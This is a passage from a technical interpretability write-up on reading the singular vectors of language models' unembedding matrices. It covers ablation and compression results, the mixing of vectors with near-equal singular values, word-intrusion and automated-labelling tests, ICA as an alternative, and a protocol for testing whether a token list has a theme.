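Results varied widely between documents, which the averages don't show. The prediction change from the bottom band was larger than that from random changes in only 47–68% of documents, but in 83–93% when measured relative to logit distance. In the median document, the loss rose about as much as under random changes. The 10% of documents with the largest excess over random changes accounted for 63–115% of the total excess. Shares above 100% occur where the excess in the other documents was negative overall. The loss tended to rise where the bottom band contained an above-average share of the difference between the leading candidates.

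The pattern also appeared in program code, at earlier text positions and in two instruction-tuned models. The comparison at equal length failed in one of 56 combinations of model, text type and position, for Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code. It also failed for Pythia-70M when Xu decomposed the matrix as stored, without centring it or folding in the gain.

The models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 128 tokens long. The instruction-tuned models were run on plain web text instead of conversations. Replacing one band with its average may also produce hidden states that never occur when the model runs normally.

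### Truncating W by singular value

Compression is a practical test of ranking directions by singular value. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values makes W smaller and gives the closest approximation to the matrix for its size. Xu removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions this way, correcting for the average hidden state but not retraining the model.

In every model and at every size, removing the smallest singular directions raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. At 20%, the additional loss was between 0.11 and 1.24 nats, and an extra 1.24 nats makes perplexity about 3.5 times as high. The approximation is designed to change the logits as little as possible, and in almost every case it did change them less than random removal, despite the higher loss.

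Xu solved the problem by ranking directions by how much removing each one would affect predictions, estimated using F on the 512 calibration documents, and removing those with the smallest effect. At 20% removal, the loss was 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than with random removal. A method that accounts for how much hidden states vary along each direction did slightly better still in most models, although it aims to preserve the logits rather than the probabilities. The main weakness of singular values for compression therefore seems to be that they ignore where hidden states lie.

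Small singular values can also matter in a model's internal weight matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that removing them after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance.

### The disagreement with HARP

Xu repeated *HARP*'s removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models Hu and colleagues used, decomposing the matrix as stored. The original top token stayed in first place in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. Predictions changed 4.3 times as much as they did after the random removals.

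The results for Qwen3 were less clear, because the bottom 5% of the stored matrix's singular directions hold about half or more of the hidden state's squared length in these models. Removing that much from any set of directions disrupts the model. The top token stayed on top in 15–16% of documents, slightly more often than under random removals (5–13%). But when it fell, it tended to fall much further. In Qwen3-8B, its median rank was 37,732 after the removal from *HARP* and 1,110 after the random ones.

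Hu and colleagues tested tokens that the models generated in answer to questions, while Xu used ordinary web text and scored the results differently. Hu and colleagues' finding may hold for the answers they examined, but it does not support the general claim that the smallest directions play no part in choosing the next token. Joshi and colleagues found that task accuracy changed little when they removed the smallest 5–15% of singular values, but a prediction on a multiple-choice test can change considerably without changing which of the four letters ranks first.

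### What the top token lists leave out

The top singular vectors describe contrasts that run through the whole vocabulary, such as common against rare tokens or one script against another. Replacing the top band damages the model, which shows that it needs these contrasts. But most of them do little to help it choose between "cup" and "glass", which are both common English nouns in lower case. Much of what separates these two tokens can lie hundreds or thousands of places down the ranking, so someone who reads only the first 30 lists will miss it.

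Listing the top tokens for the smallest singular directions would probably not help much, because a few unusual rows of the unembedding matrix can fill the whole list. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma-2-2B that lie partly along the last ten singular directions. Some strongly affected the model's confidence, mainly through the normalisation, but the tokens they promoted were mostly undertrained ones with no recognisable theme.

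The words that matter for a prediction may not be among the tokens with the largest entries in a singular vector. In Pythia-1B, which has 50,304 tokens, a typical entry of a left singular vector is about 0.004. If "cup" had an entry of 0.004 and "glass" had −0.004, the difference would be enough to affect the choice between them, but thousands of tokens would have entries of larger magnitude. Neighbouring singular values are also often almost equal among the smallest ones, so their singular vectors can mix.

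It is more useful to start from a particular choice. The difference between the two logits is a sum over all directions:

ℓ_cup − ℓ_glass = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) (u_i[cup] − u_i[glass]).

Each term is one direction's contribution to the model's preference in that sentence. The calculation requires running the model once to obtain h, but it includes every direction, regardless of how low its singular value is or where the two words rank in its token list.

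## Testing whether a token list has the theme a reader sees in it

The top tokens of vector 26 in GPT-OSS-120B include "auditor", "Auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that they share a direction for authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That may be right, but a theme this broad would fit many lists. The reader also has to guess the full words behind several tokens to see it ("sabot" could begin "saboteur" or "sabotage"). The SVD may also have mixed two unrelated patterns, or the tokens may be more alike in form than in meaning. A researcher can check for most of these problems using only the weights and the vocabulary.

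### Near-equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the SVD determines only the plane spanned by their two vectors, not the individual vectors. The smallest example has four tokens, whose rows already average to zero. The table gives two decompositions, A and B, of the same matrix.

| Token | Row of W | A: u_0 | A: u_1 | B: u_0 | B: u_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
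| ice | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both singular values are √2. Decomposition A uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one vector contrasts fire with ice and the other contrasts cat with dog. Decomposition B turns both directions by 45 degrees. Its vector 0 has fire and cat at one end and ice and dog at the other. Both decompositions are correct. A reader who saw only "fire, cat" could easily come up with a theme, such as a cosy home.

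Exact ties are rare in trained models, but near ties cause almost the same problem, because a small change in one weight can change which lists the reader sees. If the row for fire changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01), the SVD returns vectors within 0.2 degrees of those in B. If it changes to (1.01, 0) instead, the SVD returns those in A.

By the Davis–Kahan theorem, when a matrix changes, the sine of the angle a singular vector turns through is at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between that vector's singular value and the nearest other one. In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for vector 13 has Spanish field names such as ".usuario", and the list for vector 14 has assorted plurals ("taus", "centres", "knots") and German pieces ("Müll", "zwe", "Eins").

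The singular values of vectors 13 and 14, 5.42 and 5.40, are only about 0.02 apart. If the matrix changes by that much, a thousandth of σ_0, the bound allows any rotation. A change of 0.01 could turn vector 13 by up to about 30 degrees, but vector 0 by less than 0.1 degrees, because its singular value is 10.32 away from the nearest other one. The plane that vectors 13 and 14 span is more stable. The nearest singular value outside it is 5.34, so the same change could tilt it by only about 10 degrees. These are worst cases, and most changes of a given size cause less rotation.

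If the two vectors were rotated by 45 degrees, a token with an entry of *a* in one list and 0 in the other would have an entry of about 0.71*a*, positive or negative, in both. ".usuario" and "centres" could then appear side by side at the top of one list and at opposite ends of the other. The odd mixture in vector 14 may have arisen this way. Other pairs have the same problem, because neighbouring singular values from vector 12 to vector 19 differ by at most 0.09.

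A researcher can test for mixing by repeating the SVD after small changes that should not matter, such as leaving out a random tenth of the vocabulary. Dot products between the old and new right singular vectors then show which ones mixed, as in a comparison of base and tuned models. If two vectors mixed, they are worth interpreting only together, for instance by the signs of a token's entries in both, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis do.

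### More features than directions

A matrix with d columns has at most d singular vectors, and they are all perpendicular. A language model can represent more than d features if their directions are only nearly perpendicular. In a space of 2,880 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the space can hold a very large number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

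In the discussion of the logit lens, nostalgebraist argued that decomposing GPT-2's embedding matrix into perpendicular vectors would be misleading if the model used nearly perpendicular directions for its features. The largest GPT-2 has hidden states of 1,600 numbers, but it could distinguish far more than 1,600 features this way.

Suppose three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The SVD returns two perpendicular vectors for that plane, so the features cannot each have their own vector. If vector 0 points along the first feature, vector 1 has the second feature at one end and the third at the other. A reader would see a contrast between the second and third features, although each is just as opposed to the first.

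A singular vector may capture the average of many related features, which can still be worth reading. Suppose each of 100 animal words has a row that is the sum of a part shared by all the animals and a part unique to that word. The shared part and the 100 unique parts all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The leading singular value of these rows is √101, about 10, and its direction is that of the average row. Its token list would contain all the animals. The other 99 singular values all equal 1, so the decomposition doesn't determine a unique set of vectors for them, and their token lists would not reliably separate herons from newts.

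The reply fits the evidence that broad categories tend to come first in the ranking. It also limits what a token list can show, because a list of animals may come from a hundred separate features that the model never uses as a single feature. A researcher can look for separate features by taking the top 200 tokens, removing the component along v_i from their rows, and computing the cosines between the remainders. If the tokens fall into several tight groups, v_i is a sum of patterns, and each group needs its own label.

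### Word-intrusion tests

People are good at finding connections between words, so a test for a theme has to be one that a meaningless list would fail. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues developed such a test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, statistical models that describe documents as mixtures of topics and each topic as a set of probable words. In their word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and has to pick the word that does not belong.

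Almost everyone picks "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people have to guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The intruder has a low probability in the topic being tested, so that it doesn't fit by accident, and a high probability in another topic, so that it doesn't stand out merely because it is rare.

Chang and colleagues had eight paid workers judge each topic drawn from New York Times and Wikipedia articles. They told the workers to consider meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. In one topic of mostly political words, seven of the eight picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had put it there. The type of model that usually predicted unseen text best produced the topics that people found hardest to read. How readable a direction is and how much it helps prediction are therefore separate questions.

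Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, used a version with four top words and one intruder. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a large collection of mostly news text and tested both ends of every dimension, which gave 1,024 lists. Human annotators found the intruder in 31% of the lists from the original dimensions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With directions from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for choosing different axes in the same space, annotators found it in 42%.

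Agreement between the annotators was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the original dimensions, all three picked the same wrong word in 120 lists and the correct intruder in 90. Several people can therefore see the same theme in a list and still be wrong about which words belong to it. On the ICA directions, all three picked the intruder in 190 lists and the same wrong word in 82.

Musil and Mareček also ran the test on GPT-3.5. It tended to pick words in certain positions, so they repeated each question five times with the intruder in a different position, and counted the intruder as found if at least three answers were correct. GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 46% of ICA lists, 28% of lists from the original dimensions and 27% of lists from principal component analysis (PCA). Independent random guesses would meet this requirement for about 6% of lists, so even the lowest score may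 be well above chance.

PCA is the SVD of a centred matrix, so of these scores, PCA's is the closest to a result for singular vectors. But it is an average over all 512 components, and Musil and Mareček suspect that most of the later ones are noise, so a low average is weak evidence about the first 30.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that the intrusion test gives a yes-or-no result for each dimension and does not measure how readable the dimension is. In the version described there, the intruder is a word from the bottom of the same dimension. This can be a poor choice for singular vectors, because their two ends are often related. Someone shown four words for fire and one for ice might accept all five as words about temperature. Taking the intruder from another vector avoids this problem.

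### Automatic labels

When Millidge and Black used GPT-3 to label token lists in 2022, it invented themes for meaningless ones. Newer models follow instructions better, and researchers now score their labels by testing whether a model given the label in a separate prompt can make correct predictions. A high score shows that the label describes a pattern accurately, but not that the model being studied learned that pattern in training.

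In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. Llama-3.1-70B described each feature from examples of text that activated it. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were correct. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, than in larger ones.

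The labels for the random models may have been correct. Those models' features mostly responded to one token or a few, which is easy to describe and requires no training. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. When the researchers gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance, because no consistent pattern was left to describe.

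*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related comparison between fully trained autoencoders and ones with parts frozen at random values. When classifiers used five features at a time to detect a concept, the partly frozen autoencoders came within 3–8% of the fully trained ones.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, automatically labelled singular vectors from every attention head of Llama-3.2-1B. One vector in layer 11 got a label about Christmas and other festivals, which scored 0.96, compared with 0.143 for random predictions. Many other vectors scored zero, possibly because their function is too abstract for a label based on the wording of the text.

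Random features can also get high scores, so the researchers did not take the scores as proof of meaning. When they set one singular value in the festival head to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened. This is direct evidence that the head uses the corresponding direction, at least in that sentence.

Published labels can also leave out part of what a feature responds to. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia labels as positive affirmations and encouragement. Its activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. It fell to 77.0 when they made the subject a man, and to 40.75 for a man who is passionate about cars, football and video games. All three sentences are equally encouraging, so the label omits an association with gender.

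Token lists allow a stricter check than text examples, because every token in the vocabulary has an entry in u_i. One model can write a label from the top 20 tokens. A second model, given only the label, then picks the tokens that match it from a mixture of tokens ranked 21 to 200 and random tokens. If the label describes the direction, it should predict tokens that were not used to write it. Repeating the procedure on random directions in the hidden-state space shows how often labels succeed for directions that don't come from the SVD.

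### Style or spelling

Of the 15 tokens that Miyashita prints for vector 12 in GPT-OSS-120B, 12 begin with a full stop, such as ".bump", ".fly" and ".!". Only the other three, "bunny", "wink" and "hoodie", look especially playful. The vector probably has more to do with what can follow a full stop without a space, as in program code and web addresses, than with the playful, informal style a reader might see in the list.

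A tokenizer usually has different entries for a word with and without a space before it, and for its capitalised and lower-case versions. A capitalised entry is likely at the start of a sentence, and one without a space is likely after an opening bracket or in the middle of a word. A model therefore has to give these entries different logits to predict text well, whatever the word means. Patterns of capitals, spaces, hyphens and scripts in W reflect this prediction task, but they are weak evidence of a writing style.

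Gemma-2-2B's vector 14 is a better candidate for style, since its list contains commenting adverbs such as "Ironically" and "needlessly". However, 13 of the 15 tokens end in "-ly", so spelling may partly explain the list. The French "malheureusement" shows that English spelling is not the whole explanation, but it is also an adverb with a typical adverb ending.

Comparing words that differ in only one respect can separate the two readings. "Quickly" and "softly" end in "-ly" but usually describe an action, while "alas" and "perhaps" express an attitude without that ending. "Alas" should have a larger entry than "softly" if the direction is about commentary, and a smaller one if it is about adverbs or their spelling. The same comparison works for capitals and spaces. If a list of capitalised plurals has a software theme, the same words in lower case should also have large entries.

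Even if the adverb direction passes this test, that would not show that Gemma writes ironically. Any model that predicts newspaper columns must predict where "Ironically" can appear, and the word is common in serious reports. How often Gemma produces such words depends on its hidden states. If they seldom have a large component along v_14, the direction will have little effect on the text, however clear its token list is.

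### Other ways to choose directions

The mixing problem occurs because the SVD uses only the sums of squares and products of the rows' coordinates. In the example with fire and cat, those sums are the same for every pair of perpendicular directions. ICA uses more of the information in the rows. It first rescales the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes until the values along each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

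Suppose the four-token vocabulary has another 96 tokens whose rows are zero. The SVD still doesn't distinguish decomposition A from B, but the two differ in kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, 25 along the axes of B and 50 along those of A. The axes of A are further from normal because only two tokens have nonzero values on each, so ICA would separate fire and ice from cat and dog.

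Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared several choices of axes for 300-dimensional word embeddings. Their automated intrusion test measures how far an intruder lies from the top five words, relative to how far those words lie from one another. A score of 1 means the intruder does not stand out. The table shows their results alongside GPT-3.5's success rates in Musil and Mareček's test.

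| Axes | Intruder distance (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | Intruders found by GPT-3.5 (Musil and Mareček) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original ones | 1.04 | 28% |
| PCA | 1.13 | 27% |
| Varimax | 1.26 | not tested |
| ICA | 1.57 | 46% |

Varimax is an older method that rotates the axes so that each has a few large values and many small ones. In both studies ICA clearly did best, and PCA scored close to the original axes. This supports using ICA on word embeddings, but neither study tested a language model's unembedding matrix.

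Liu and Han came closer by applying ICA to the hidden states and token embeddings of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the components of their embedding matrices also describe their unembedding matrices. In GPT-2, the strongest components of the token "bank" had labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". ICA had put meaning and spelling on separate axes, whereas a singular vector may combine them.

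Expert annotators labelled 150 randomly chosen components from the three models and were highly confident about 127 of the labels. For each of those 127 components, a second expert wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not. The results fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. However, the second expert had seen the original labels. Nobody labelled random directions in the same way, so the study does not show how often people would give those confident labels too.

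ICA starts from random values, so two runs give somewhat different components. Musil and Mareček found that a large share, but not all, of the components in one run had a close match in the other. Fitting can also fail. With a million hidden states per layer, a standard procedure gave stable results for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers, and Liu and Han needed several adjustments to raise that to 10. Like the SVD, ICA cannot return more than d directions.

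Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary with many more features than a hidden state has coordinates, and describe each hidden state with a few of those features. Liu and Han compared methods using sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict the topic or another property of a text. They found ICA competitive with public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. ICA and the autoencoders often found different directions. Among nine example ICA components, the cosine similarity with the nearest autoencoder feature ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. Autoencoders can also take a lot of computing power to train. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

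If the token lists for the unembedding matrix's leading singular vectors look mixed, running ICA on those vectors is a reasonable next step. A theme that appears with both SVD and ICA is less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If ICA splits a list into two clear themes, SVD had probably combined them.

### A test protocol

The following steps put a proposed theme through increasingly demanding tests. The first three need only the weights, the vocabulary and some judges.

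1. Print both ends of the vector, with about 50 tokens from each, and a sample from the middle. Record the gaps to the neighbouring singular values. Write down the proposed theme and a few tokens that should rank high if it is correct, then look up their entries.

2. Take a block of vectors with similar singular values, such as vectors 12 to 19 in GPT-OSS-120B, and rotate them at random among themselves. If U_B holds their left singular vectors as columns and R is a random rotation, the new vectors are the columns of U_B R. Print their token lists too. If these are as readable as the originals, any theme belongs to the block as a whole, and the individual vectors have no special status. Keep vector 0 out of the block, because its frequency pattern would appear in every mixture.

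3. Run a blind intrusion test on the original lists, the rotated ones and lists from random directions in the hidden-state space. For each question, draw four tokens from the top 20 and an intruder from the top of another list. Match the intruder to the others in script, capitals, leading space and approximate frequency, so that form does not give it away. Judges should not know which kind of list they are seeing. With five choices and 20 questions about a list, guessing gives four correct answers on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. Among 100 meaningless lists, about one would still pass.

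4. Repeat the analysis on a second training run with the same tokenizer. The right singular vectors of two runs are not comparable, because each run has its own coordinates, but the left ones have matching entries for every token. A dot product near 1 or −1 means that the pattern has recurred.

5. Move the model's hidden states along v_i while it generates text, and see what changes.

A vector can fail the fourth test even if its theme is real. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied PCA and ICA separately to word embeddings for different languages, then paired the axes across languages and used them to translate English words. With one set of embeddings, the correct translation ranked first for 19.5% of words using ICA axes and 0.9% using PCA axes. The embeddings for different languages had much in common, but their individual PCA axes did not match.

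It is therefore worth comparing whole blocks as well. For an old vector u_i and the new vectors u′_j in a block, the sum

Σ_j (u_i · u′_j)²

is 1 if the old vector lies entirely within the space that the new ones span, and close to 0 if it has nothing to do with them. A value near 1 without any single close match means that the pattern has recurred in a different mixture.

Developers of large models rarely release a second training run, but two sizes of the same model can be compared instead. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary, so the entries of their left singular vectors correspond to the same tokens even though their hidden states differ in size. If a pattern appears in both, it does not depend on one model's size or random starting weights. It could still come from the tokenizer or from shared training text.

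In the fifth test, the shift raises the logits of the listed tokens by construction, so finding more of them in the output is not evidence that the list has the theme. For vector 13 of GPT-OSS-120B, with the gain left out of W, a shift of 10 raises the logit of a token with an entry of 0.02 by about 1.1, which triples its odds relative to a token with an entry of zero.

To test whether Gemma's adverb direction carries an ironic style, a researcher could generate passages with and without the shift, delete the listed adverbs so that only changes in the rest of the text count, and ask blind judges which passages sound more ironic. As a control, the researcher could shift other passages by the same distance along a rotated vector from the same block. The shift should keep v_i · h within the range it covers on ordinary text, since a larger shift can produce hidden states that never occur naturally.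 Because the shift acts after the last layer, it can influence later sentences only through the tokens the model has already chosen.

A researcher can also measure when the component along v_i is large, without changing the hidden states. Liu and Han's paired prompts are a good example to follow. Their GPT-2 component labeled "After" scored −22.4 at the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", and −1.0 when "when" replaced it. A similar test of Gemma's adverb list could use one prompt that ends after "The fire station burned down.", where "Ironically" is a natural next word, and another that ends after "She closed the door", where "quietly" is. If v_14 · h is high in both places, the direction is probably about adverbs. If it is high only after the fire station prompt, the result supports the ironic reading.
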